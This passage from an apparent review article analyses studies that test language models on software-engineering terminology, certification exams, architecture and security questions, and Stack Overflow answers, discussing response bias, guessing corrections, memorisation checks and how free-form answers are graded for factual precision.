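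Nobody seems to have tested newer models on the 122 misconceptions. Three studies from 2026 cite this line of work but use other material. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) uses questions that users really asked. *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge* (Chai, Sun and Staddon, 2026) tested whether five GPT and Gemini models could recognise impostor scams and identity theft in consumers' complaints. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the scams, but all five models had trouble with identity theft. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on 450 requests for help with privacy and security. The average score was 82%, but one response in ten scored below 65%. These results suggest that newer models usually give sound security advice, but the 21.3% error rate applies only to two products from 2023.

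### Correct definitions and their altered twins

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) used both correct and incorrect statements about software engineering, based on ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. This international standard defines the field's vocabulary and draws on 141 other standards. The answer key therefore rests on expert consensus, and no experiment could disprove it.

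The standard has 5,381 definitions. The researchers wrote software to make a subtly wrong version of each, and it succeeded for 4,618. They dropped the rest, most of which were too short, leaving 4,618 correct definitions and 4,618 altered ones.

The software first tried to shorten a definition by analysing its grammar and deleting one phrase that qualified the meaning, while keeping the subject, main verb and object. It looked first for a phrase beginning with a preposition, then for a relative clause, an adjective and finally an apposition (a noun phrase that renames another). For example, it deleted "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter as a "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" and how that network is trained. This method produced 2,678 of the twins.

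Where shortening failed, the software swapped words, which produced the other 1,940 twins. It replaced nouns and certain technical adjectives with words of related but different meaning. To find them, it used GloVe, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, with a maximum of 1. The researchers accepted replacements with a cosine between 0.55 and 0.70, because lower values mostly produced obvious nonsense and higher values often produced synonyms. They also swapped some pairs directly, such as "source" and "target". For example, the standard describes an ontology as the "logical structure of the terms used to describe a domain of knowledge", while its twin has the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects".

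Ejaz and colleagues wrongly expected the models to accept nearly all the correct definitions, because the standard was probably in their training data, and to miss many of the alterations, because people often use the terms loosely online.

### What the models accepted and rejected

The researchers tested five models, one of them in two configurations. "With reasoning" means the model works through the question in intermediate text before it answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

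| Model | Accepts correct definitions | Rejects altered definitions | Balanced accuracy | Share of all definitions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% | 19% |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% | 15% |
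| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% | 10% |

The row for GPT-5 Nano includes only 4,355 of the altered definitions. The model's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to 62%, depending on how it answered the missing 263.

GPT-5.2 without reasoning would have ranked first on a test of only altered definitions and last on a test of only correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked last on the former and first on the latter. GPT-5.2 without reasoning detected 96% of the alterations mainly because it rejected nine out of ten definitions, whether or not they were correct. Its balanced accuracy is only six points higher than if it had answered "false" every time.

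A model with such a strong bias toward rejecting claims would also do badly on the 17 claims, even with good knowledge of the research. The 2024 assistants had the opposite bias and accepted most of those claims. The questions and products differed too much to show that models have become more likely to reject claims since then. But if the 17 claims were tested again and scored with the old key, a change in bias could easily be mistaken for a change in knowledge.

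For a developer, the practical question is how much to trust a verdict. Suppose that nine in ten of the definitions a developer checks are correct. When GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejects one, the chance that it really is faulty is

(0.1 × 0.962) / (0.1 × 0.962 + 0.9 × 0.837) ≈ 11%

The chance was already 10% before the developer asked, so the rejection adds almost no information. The same calculation gives 22% for Opus, so a rejection by Opus is a reason to look the term up, though about four in five of these rejections will be false alarms.

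Balanced accuracy removes the effect of bias completely only if a model either knows an answer or guesses. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, starts from a different picture. Each definition seems more or less correct to the model, which accepts those above some cut-off. If these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct definitions and one for altered ones, the distance between the curves is

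d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(1 − true rejection rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. This distance comes to about 1.3 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but only 1.0 for Opus. On this assumption, GPT-5.2 with reasoning was better than Opus at telling good definitions from bad ones, and its cut-off was simply much too strict. With the best possible cut-off it would have reached a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while Opus was already close to its own maximum of 69%.

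The models' explanations give this reading some support. Ejaz and colleagues read 200 replies from each configuration and judged the reasoning as well as the verdict. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrongly rejected a correct definition, its criticism was coherent and accurate in 62% of the sampled cases, but it demanded more precision than the standard requires. The other five configurations reasoned poorly in 86% to 98% of their wrong rejections, mostly inventing faults or misreading the definition. Opus had the opposite problem of accepting altered definitions. In 62% of the sampled cases where it did so, it showed some awareness of the alteration but then justified accepting it.

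### How models filled in the missing words

In fault-tolerant systems, standby redundancy means that spare components are "left inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element". The altered version ends at "occurs". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted it, but supplied the missing detail in its explanation, which described the spare as taking over when the *primary* element fails.

Opus did the same with demand paging, a technique in which a computer moves blocks of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when it needs them. The altered definition left out where the blocks go. Opus wrote that they go "into main memory" and marked the definition as correct.

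Ejaz and colleagues found 78 altered definitions that both reasoning configurations accepted and at least one of the others rejected. They suggest that broad knowledge can lead a model to fill in a gap that a more literal reader would notice. The two examples clearly show this happening, but they are weaker evidence that models without reasoning read more carefully. Those models rejected 78% to 90% of everything they were given, so they would have rejected most of these 78 definitions anyway.

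GPT-5.2 is the only model that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it accepted about twice as many correct definitions (33.2% against 16.3%) and caught almost exactly the same share of alterations, which raised its balanced accuracy by about eight points. Ejaz and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not consistently improve results, but the overall figures don't suggest that it does harm either.

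People also fill gaps when they read. A developer who saw the shortened definition of standby redundancy would probably understand it as intended and see nothing to correct. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the task. It does no harm when the reader only wants the term explained, but someone checking the wording of a contract or safety requirement could miss an important omission.

### Is a shortened definition false?

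When software deletes a qualifying phrase, the definition usually becomes broader. For example, spare components in standby redundancy do stay inoperative until a failure occurs, so the shortened definition is still true but less precise. The software chose which phrases to delete based on grammar. The researchers added safeguards against broken sentences and inspected many of the replacement words themselves, but they don't describe any expert review to confirm that each altered definition was wrong.

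The word swaps are usually clearer errors, and every model caught them more often than the other kind of alteration. The table shows the two kinds separately. The researchers give only one acceptance rate for each model, so each balanced accuracy figure combines that rate with the rejection rate for one kind of alteration.

| Model | Rejects shortened | Rejects word-swapped | Balanced accuracy, shortened | Balanced accuracy, word-swapped |
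|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 48.4% | 83.2% | 61% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 91.6% | 98.3% | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 93.9% | 99.0% | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 87.2% | 96.0% | 60% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 89.6% | 95.5% | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 94.4% | 98.7% | 55% | 58% |

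Opus leads only because of its results on the word-swapped definitions. On the shortened ones, it scores below Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with reasoning because it accepted about half of them. If many of those are acceptable, Opus loses marks for sensible verdicts and the other models gain them for being too strict.

All the models missed the same 69 alterations, and 62 of these were shortened definitions. One original definition described a "conversational" system as one in which the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialogue. The altered version left out "between the user and the system", so it could also cover two machines talking to each other. Ejaz and colleagues call the phrase crucial but admit that people would also struggle to notice its absence.

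Swapping a word to make a statement false can also make it unnatural English. An English speaker would not write "a domain of aspects", and a model can reject the phrase for that reason even if it has not learned what an ontology is. Ejaz and colleagues make a similar point, noting that language models learn by predicting which words fit a context, which is the same skill needed to spot a word that doesn't belong. The 79% for Opus may therefore overstate its understanding of the terms.

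### Did the prompt name the term?

The prompt asks "Is this technical definition correct?", gives the definition, and then asks for an answer of true or false with an explanation. As printed, it has a slot for the definition but none for the term. The researchers also write that they kept only the text of the definition from each entry in the standard. If the models received only that text, they had to judge whether "variable used to define the structure of a neural network", for example, was correct without knowing that it was meant to define a hyperparameter.

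That question has no proper answer, because the phrase would be a poor definition of "weight" but a reasonable one of "hyperparameter". A careful reader might well reject it as incomplete. A missing term would make models less likely to accept correct definitions in particular, which is where they did worst. It would also explain some of the bad reasoning, since a model that has to guess the term would often pick the wrong concept, and the researchers' categories of bad reasoning include replies that misidentify the concept or rest on the wrong one.

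A model could easily identify some terms from their definitions, such as standby redundancy, whose definition mentions fault tolerance and redundant elements. Other definitions are much vaguer. Until someone repeats the test with every term clearly named, the low acceptance rates are weak evidence that models don't know the vocabulary. The comparison between models is somewhat more reliable because they all received the same prompt.

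### Does the question invite fault-finding?

Asking a person "is this correct?" may prompt them to look for mistakes, and requiring a model to explain its verdict may have the same effect. Ejaz and colleagues used a single prompt, so their study can't show how much the wording mattered. Research on code review offers some evidence, because it also uses correct and faulty versions of the same program.

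*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could judge if a program met a written requirement. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct and a faulty program. In one version of the test, the models gave only a verdict. In another, they also had to explain any rejection and supply a corrected program. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when they had to explain and repair. According to a later replication, the increase averaged 18.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.8 to 52.0.

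That replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), found a much smaller effect in six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked to explain and fix, the original models had rejected an average of 60.7% of the supposedly correct programs. The newer models, given the same prompts and scored with the original answer key, rejected 20.3%. The replication also checked the answer key and found that some of the "correct" programs were faulty. For one of the three sets of tasks, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so it could not have caught an error.

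With labels corrected in a first audit, asking the models for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised wrong rejections by 5.4 percentage points. Farrag then found defects in another 79 programs that the audit had passed. After the labels were corrected again, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs either way. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 98% with only a verdict and 97% with the explanation and fix.

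Asking current models for explanations therefore does seem to increase fault-finding, but only by a few percentage points. The prompt for the definitions asked for an explanation and no repair, so its effect was probably no larger, although the models tested on definitions were older and Farrag's models judged short programs with a stated requirement. An effect of that size can't account for the rejection of 25% to 84% of correct definitions. The missing term might explain much more of it, since Farrag's models were always told what the program was supposed to do.

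## Tests drawn from professional exams and textbooks

The software that altered the ISO definitions could not check whether its changes made them false. Professional exams have an advantage because specialists write the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on such questions, using answer keys based on expert consensus.

### Sixty models and the software testing exams

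The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), a non-profit that certifies software testers, publishes sample exams with answers, at levels from foundation to expert and in specialities such as game testing. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) tested 60 models released up to the end of 2025 on 30 of these exams, with 1,171 multiple-choice questions in total. They left out the essay questions in the expert exams. The pass mark is 65%.

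Only Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the 7 August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 passed all 30 exams, but several other models came so close that the difference means little. The undated GPT-5, which has the same architecture and parameters as the dated version, gave slightly more correct answers in total (985 against 983) but failed the exam for gambling-industry testers with 64.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest total and failed the same exam with 62.5%. The best open model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, passed 27 exams.

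ISTQB assigns each question a level based on what it requires of the candidate. The table shows the share of correct answers at each level for five of the models, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Recall (114 questions) | Understanding (667) | Applying (245) | Analysing (135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 97% | 86% | 81% | 76% |
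| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 87% | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72% | 63% | 53% | 53% |

Ul Haq and Cabot conclude that scores fall as the level rises. That is true of the two models that passed everything, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o did worse at applying a concept than at analysing a situation. The prompt may partly explain this, because it limited answers to the chosen option and "nothing else", which left no room for visible working on questions that needed several steps.

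In Brown and Cusati's study, Claude 3 Haiku rejected none of the 17 claims and tied for first place with 76%. On the testing exams, it got about 60% right, the lowest total of any commercial model. The exams were probably harder, and the competing models were certainly stronger, but agreeing with everything also earns no credit on an exam.

All 60 models missed the same 15 questions. If they had been guessing among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be 0.75⁶⁰, or about three in 100 million. Either something led the models to wrong answers, or the answer key was doubtful. One of the 15 questions asks for an example of a "typical" input device for games and offers a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The keyed answer is the touch screen, because phones, portable consoles and modern slot machines have them, but many people would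 choose the joystick.

Ul Haq and Cabot found that most of the 15 questions ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. Others have very similar options, concern specialised fields such as casino systems, or require several steps of reasoning. Ul Haq and Cabot recommend that exam writers include enough information to separate the options, which would help human candidates too.

### Did the models remember the sample exams?

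The questions and answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. To check, Ul Haq and Cabot took 87 questions that each of the two top models had answered correctly, spread across the exams and difficulty levels. They changed each question in up to six ways, and a certified tester confirmed that the meaning had not changed. This produced 515 altered questions per model.

| Change | GPT-5 errors | Gemini 3 Flash errors |
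|---|---|---|
| Synonyms replace some words | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| Irrelevant options replace all the originals, plus "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the altered questions correctly and Gemini 91.5%. Both had scored 100% on the chosen questions before the alterations, so comparing these figures with the models' lower exam scores is misleading.

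The fall from 100% doesn't measure memorisation either, because lucky guesses can also cause it. Suppose a model can reliably answer 80 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 20. It will get about 85 right, five of them by luck. If rewording makes it guess again on those five, it will miss about four, and its score on the 85 will drop by more than four percentage points without any memorisation. A random sample of questions, including some that the models had missed, would have avoided this problem.

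The test rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model learns only the letter of each answer. Such a model would have failed when the options changed places, and both models made very few errors there. The test is weaker evidence that the models had not memorised the wording of the answers. In one example, "Which of the following statements is true for feature phones?" became "Which of the given claims is true for feature phones?", which anyone who had seen the original would recognise.

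The last change in the table removes the published answer from the options, which makes the questions harder to answer from memory. GPT-5 missed about 14% of these questions and Gemini about 9%. Both usually detected that no listed answer was right, which suggests that they had learned more than the published answers.

### Scrum and the cost of a single word

Scrum is a way of organising a team's work in short cycles called sprints. The Scrum Guide, a brief official document, sets out its roles and rules. Candidates must score 85% to pass the exam for the introductory certificate, Professional Scrum Master I.

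*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 993 practice questions from a training provider. Each model was tested with a plain prompt, a prompt asking for brief reasoning first, and a prompt asking it to justify its answer from the Scrum Guide. All three models passed with every prompt. Their best scores were 97.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, 92.4% for GPT-5 mini and 90.7% for DeepSeek Chat 3.2. Scores differed more between models than between prompts.

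The researchers ran every combination of model and prompt five times. The standard deviation of the total score was between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and the largest gap between two runs was 1.6 points. The researchers describe this as low variability. That is true of the total scores, but individual answers could still have changed a good deal between runs, because a question that goes from right to wrong can cancel out one that goes from wrong to right.

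A model's total score can vary little between runs even when many of its answers change. If a model decided 100 of the 993 questions by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of its total would be √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, or about 0.5 points. GPT-5 mini's least steady result, 0.58, is therefore compatible with a hundred or more unstable answers, while Gemini's steadiest result, 0.1, is compatible with only about four. A developer who asks one question needs to know how often that answer changes, which the spread of the totals doesn't show.

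For a smaller sample of 96 questions, Vilar and colleagues compared three formats. Some of the difference between them comes from luck, which helps much more on true-or-false questions. With k again as the share of known answers, and g as the chance of a lucky guess on the rest, the expected accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

The table applies this correction on the assumption that each question has four options, two of them correct in the multiple-answer format, as in the researchers' published examples.

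| Format (32 questions each) | Accuracy | Chance of guessing right | Accuracy corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 94.5% | 25% | 93% |
| Several correct answers | 88.2% | 17% | 86% |
| True or false | 87.5% | 50% | 75% |

The true-or-false questions look about as hard as those with several answers before the correction and are clearly the hardest after it, although the sample is so small that one question is worth about three points. The 17 claims were closest to the true-or-false format, so scores from ordinary multiple-choice exams may overstate how well a model would judge the claims.

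The errors help explain the difficulty. All three models accepted the statement that "the Product Owner is the main person responsible for engaging the stakeholders". The Product Owner decides what the team should build next, and in many companies is also the main contact for customers. But the Scrum Guide gives the responsibility to the whole team, so the answer key marks the statement false. The models gave the same answer even when prompted to rely on the Guide. Their answer matched the view of ordinary practitioners, which differs here from that of the certifying body.

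In another statement, the product backlog, the list of work still to do, "might commit to" a product goal. The answer key marks this false because the commitment is compulsory. Vilar and colleagues think the models answered "true" because they gave too little weight to "might". But whatever must be the case also might be the case, so "true" is a logically defensible answer.

They accept that some questions are flawed. One asks where a team records its most important improvements after reviewing a sprint. The answer key gives the product backlog, on the grounds that all work comes from there. Every model chose the next sprint's backlog, which the Scrum Guide explicitly allows.

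Faulty or contestable questions like these can lower the score for a whole topic. The models scored only 50% to 62% on stakeholders and customers, but the sample had just eight questions on that topic.

### Software architecture

A system's architecture consists of its main parts, how they communicate, and the constraints on both. Architects work from established patterns and trade-offs, so their field suits an exam. In *SAKE*, Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026) built a test of 2,154 four-option multiple-choice questions. They took the eight categories from two standard textbooks, *Software Architecture in Practice* and *Design Patterns*, but wrote the questions themselves. Each wrote questions for the other two to approve, so the answer key depends on agreement among the three.

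The researchers tested 11 models on 2,114 of the questions, keeping the other 40 as worked examples. Without examples, scores ranged from 91.0% for GPT 5.4 Nano to 94.0% for GPT 5.4. GPT 5.4 beat the much cheaper Qwen3 235B by only 12 questions, a gap well within what chance would produce. Including five worked examples in the prompt helped some models slightly and hurt others, with DeepSeek v3.2 falling from 93.6% to 89.4%.

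The categories differed more than the models did. These are the results without examples.

| Category | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality attributes, such as security and availability | 98.2% | 97.2–99.0% |
| Patterns for creating objects | 97.1% | 95.2–99.0% |
| Patterns for how objects interact | 93.5% | 91.3–95.3% |
| Patterns for combining objects | 91.8% | 89.4–93.1% |
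| Practices for systems that must grow | 90.8% | 88.4–93.0% |
| Architectural styles | 90.8% | 89.5–92.2% |
| Architecture for quantum computing | 90.3% | 85.0–92.7% |
| Architectural solutions | 89.5% | 86.6–91.1% |

Questions about architectural solutions ask which design would achieve a stated goal, so they are the closest to what a developer might ask for advice on. Models did worse on the longer questions in this category, although they did worst on the shortest questions in the test as a whole. Santilli and colleagues suggest that long scenarios contain more solutions that are plausible but wrong. But the test did not ask the same questions at different lengths, so length itself may not be the cause.

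Large and small models all scored near 90% on architectural solutions. They may share a gap in their knowledge. But good architects can disagree in this category, so some of the remaining 10% may be questions where the three researchers' preferred answer is open to dispute.

### From recall to harder security tasks

In all the tests so far, the model chooses an answer from a list. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) starts with such questions and moves on to written work. It follows Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research with six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

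To test remembering, the researchers collected 266 multiple-choice questions from websites and online courses and paraphrased them all to make memorised answers less useful. To test evaluating, they had each model write a report on the threats to each of 26 small web applications with known weaknesses, and graders marked the reports out of 100. Where the table gives a range, the researchers ran the model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is.

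| Model | Website questions | Course questions | Threat reports (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 84% | 88% | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83–84% | 88–89% | 69–87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 70–73% | 89% | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 81% | 79% | 67–68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 71–74% | 75–77% | 47–49 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that performance falls substantially on the harder tasks. This was true of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, small open models with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, but not of GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini averaged 8.7 out of 10 on five graduate course projects, which tested the creating level, while Llama averaged about 6 or less. Llama and GPT-4o Mini scored almost the same on the website questions, but their scores on the threat reports differed by more than 30 points, so good recall was a poor guide to performance on harder work.

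The levels don't share a common scale, so the size of any fall in scores between them is uncertain. The graders marked each part of a threat report from 1 to 5, so even a worthless report would get about 20 out of 100. The scores also depended on human judgement, and two raters often disagreed. Their agreement on samples of the written answers to quizzes and coding tasks, measured by kappa, was only 0.41 and 0.42, hardly better than Brown and Cusati's 0.398. Changing only the temperature raised the scores of Gemini's reports by almost 19 points, with one report per application at each setting.

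The researchers also calculate a "knowledge boundary" for each model, the highest level it reaches without falling below a chosen threshold at that level or any lower one. At the strictest threshold, GPT-4o Mini reached the "evaluating" level at the low temperature but no level at the high one, even though its threat reports were equally good at both. This drop probably happened because its accuracy on the website questions fell from 73% to 70%, which made it fail the first level and therefore ruled out all the higher ones.

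### What a list of options changes

Multiple-choice questions avoid the ambiguous answers that made up a quarter of the replies about the 17 claims, and a program can mark thousands of replies without a human rater. But the scoring hides any uncertainty, as it does with forced yes-or-no answers. In SAKE, the marking program assigned a random letter to any reply in which it could not find one, so a refusal had a one-in-four chance of counting as correct. In the ISTQB study, some of the weaker models asked for clarification, merged two options into one, or chose an option "R" that did not exist.

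Marking rules also differ for questions with several correct answers. One Scrum question asks for the two best times to refine the product backlog. The models usually chose one correct option and one wrong one. Vilar and colleagues gave no credit for this, but Ul Haq and Cabot's rules would have given it half marks.

Multiple-choice options also let a model find the answer by elimination. One of SAKE's printed questions about architectural solutions describes a financial system that takes 14 hours to rebuild its data from a log of past events, when the limit is two hours. The business insists on keeping the exact transaction history. One option would permanently delete events older than 30 days, another would allow changes to the stored events, and a third would discard the data store that the system has to rebuild. A careful reader can reject all three from the description alone, without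 knowing why the fourth, which uses regular snapshots and parallel processing, would work. A developer who asks an assistant for a design has no such list, so the assistant would have to come up with snapshots itself.

### Where an exam answer and the research part ways

One of the seven principles of testing in ISTQB's foundation syllabus is that early testing saves time and money. A common argument for it is that a defect costs more to fix the later someone finds it.

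TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) traces this belief to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described the rising cost in 1976. His chart, which other people redrew as pyramids and histograms, showed the cost climbing with each phase of a project. Later versions added a flatter curve for smaller projects, which suggests that the effect depends on the kind of project.

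O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes Kent Beck, a pioneer of agile methods, on Extreme Programming, in which teams put off decisions as long as they can. Beck argued that this method is possible only if the cost curve is flat rather than steep.

Menzies and colleagues found no consistent rise in their 171 projects and concluded that the effect is "not some constant across all projects". They inferred that a company that buys a new development process because it promises to catch defects sooner has no guarantee of getting its money back.

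An exam question might ask why testers should review requirements before anyone writes code. The expected answer is that defects found then cost less to fix than those found later. The other options are that no further testing will be necessary, that the program will have no defects, and that developers can skip their own checks. These three are absurd, so a model would choose the expected answer even if its training data didn't include the research.

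Suppose a developer then asks the same model whether research shows that defects consistently cost more to fix the later they are found. A model that draws only on the syllabus would answer yes, which misreports the evidence. A better-informed model would answer that costs rose this way in data from large systems of the 1970s, but not in a much larger study of newer projects. Both models can give the expected answer in the exam and get the same mark. A model that rejected the expected answer because of the research would lose only one mark out of 40 in the foundation exam, where 26 are enough to pass.

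None of the four studies reports how its models answered a pair of questions like this, so nobody knows how often the two answers conflict. The principle of early testing may still be sound, because Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of resolving an issue, not the harm a defect does to customers before anyone finds it. An assistant could therefore be right to recommend early testing even if the reason it gives is wrong.

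Consensus can also overlook a belief that the data support. Shrikanth and Menzies took their ten beliefs about defects from a survey of 395 practitioners. The most popular belief was that files with a complicated history of changes tend to be buggy. 76% agreed with it, but its support in the data was relatively weak. Only 30% agreed with the least popular belief, which was about code ownership and was one of the two with strong support. An exam board that followed majority opinion would probably teach the first belief and leave out the second.

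## Free-form answers judged by experts

A developer who asks an assistant for advice usually gets several paragraphs rather than a list of options. A grader must first decide whether to mark the reply as a whole or statement by statement, and the same reply can fail under one method and score well under the other. Most research on such replies uses questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and the asker can mark one reply as accepted.

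### Splitting an answer into statements

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives a short history of statement-by-statement grading. FActScore, from 2023, divides a text into "atomic facts", which each contain a single piece of information. A checker then looks for evidence for each one. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the resulting score, called factual precision:

precision = supported statements / all statements

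A later method, SAFE, also rewrites vague references such as "it" and drops statements that are irrelevant to the question. Critics found that SAFE also dropped many checkable statements. Their own method, VeriScore, leaves out only statements that nobody could verify. This distinction matters for software advice because a recommendation such as "start with a small pilot project" is neither true nor false.

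Language models now do most of the work of splitting answers into statements, and they seem to do it well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 statements that a model had extracted from 15 long answers. Only one statement misreported the answer it came from, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. These results don't show that a model can judge whether the statements are true, which is harder.

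### An answer that is 90% right and still wrong

Suppose a developer asks whether test-driven development improves quality, and an assistant's reply contains the ten statements below. The reply is invented, but the facts come from the experiments by Santos and colleagues.

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In test-driven development, a programmer writes an automated test before the code | True |
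| The programmer repeats this in short cycles | True |
| Researchers have tested the practice in controlled experiments | True |
| Earlier reviews mostly favoured it | True |
| Many older studies compared it with the waterfall model | True |
| The waterfall model has no short cycles | True |
| Santos and colleagues ran 12 experiments | True |
| The experiments had 411 participants | True |
| The participants were new to the practice | True |
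| They produced significantly better programs with it | False |

Nine of the ten statements are true, so the precision is 90%. A grader who fails any answer with an error would mark the reply wrong. That strictness is reasonable here, because the only false statement is the one that answers the question.

Now suppose the reply gets the last statement right but gives the number of participants as 441. The precision is still 90% and the strict grader still fails it, but the developer gets sound advice. For this reason, *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues that a score should account for each statement's importance.

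The score also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If the last four rows formed one statement, the reply would have six true statements out of seven, or 86%. *TriQua* (2026) addresses this by separating a core assertion from its details, such as a year, so that one wrong detail no longer makes the whole statement count as false.

Strict grading penalizes long answers most. If each statement has an independent probability q of being right, an answer with n statements is free of errors with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.96, an answer with five statements is fully correct 82% of the time, but one with 18 statements is fully correct only 48% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding can make a whole paragraph wrong, so the true effect of length is smaller.

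A reply that consists of one safe, true sentence has a precision of 100%, so graders also measure recall, or completeness. *FactCorrector* sets a target of K supported statements and calculates recall as S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where S is the number of supported statements in the answer. With K = 15, the example above has a recall of 9/15, or 60%. But an assistant can raise this score by adding true statements that nobody needs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead collects the facts that matter for the question from retrieved documents and measures how many of them the answer covers. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) similarly uses a reference answer written by an expert and scores each reply from 0 to 5 for its coverage of the main teaching points.

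### The Purdue study of 517 questions

The best-known study of this kind is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue University (2023; final version 2024). They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They drew the questions from a March 2023 copy of the site and balanced them by popularity, age and type (conceptual, how-to or debugging).

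The researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, which took about 216 hours of work. They compared each answer with the accepted one and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. Two of them labelled small batches together and revised the rules until their agreement, measured by a variant of kappa, rose from 0.45 to 0.83. They then divided the remaining answers between them.

They found at least one error in 52% of the answers and none in 48%. The two numbers are easy to swap, and 52% is the share that was wrong. The errors fell into four classes, and one answer could contain several:

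- **Conceptual errors**, in 54% of the wrong answers, where ChatGPT misunderstood the question.
- **Factual errors** (36%), such as an invented link or a claim that a function solves a problem when it doesn't.
- **Code errors** (28%), mostly wrong logic or misuse of a library. Only 2% were errors of syntax.
- **Terminology errors** (12%), such as labelling Python code as Perl.

The largest class shows that "incorrect information" is a broad term here. One user asked how to use public and private access modifiers, which control what other parts of a program can reach, and ChatGPT explained the benefits of encapsulation instead. Every sentence of such a reply could be true, so it might get a perfect score for precision.

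Kabir and colleagues also judged 77% of the answers verbose, because they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. They rated 65% comprehensive, meaning they gave a complete solution to every part of the question. Since only 48% were correct, at least 17% of all answers were comprehensive but wrong.

ChatGPT did better on the most viewed questions (55% correct) than on the least viewed (42%), and better on questions from before its release (53%) than on later ones (42%). The researchers attribute these differences to how much its training data contained on each topic. The type of question made no significant difference. Conceptual questions, which come closest to general claims about software, had an error rate of 52%, the same as the whole set.

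The study gives no error rate for the human answers, so it can't show how much worse ChatGPT was by the same standard. It also gives the share of answers with an error but not the share of wrong sentences. The researchers mention that some of the answers with errors were mostly wrong and others had only a few wrong sentences.

### Whether readers notice the errors

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers. The set had eight questions, and ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the questions on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about them.

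Participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Since 63% of all ChatGPT's answers in the set were wrong, most of the preferred ones would probably have been wrong even if chosen at random. Still, the 77% suggests that participants who chose ChatGPT were poor at picking out its correct answers.

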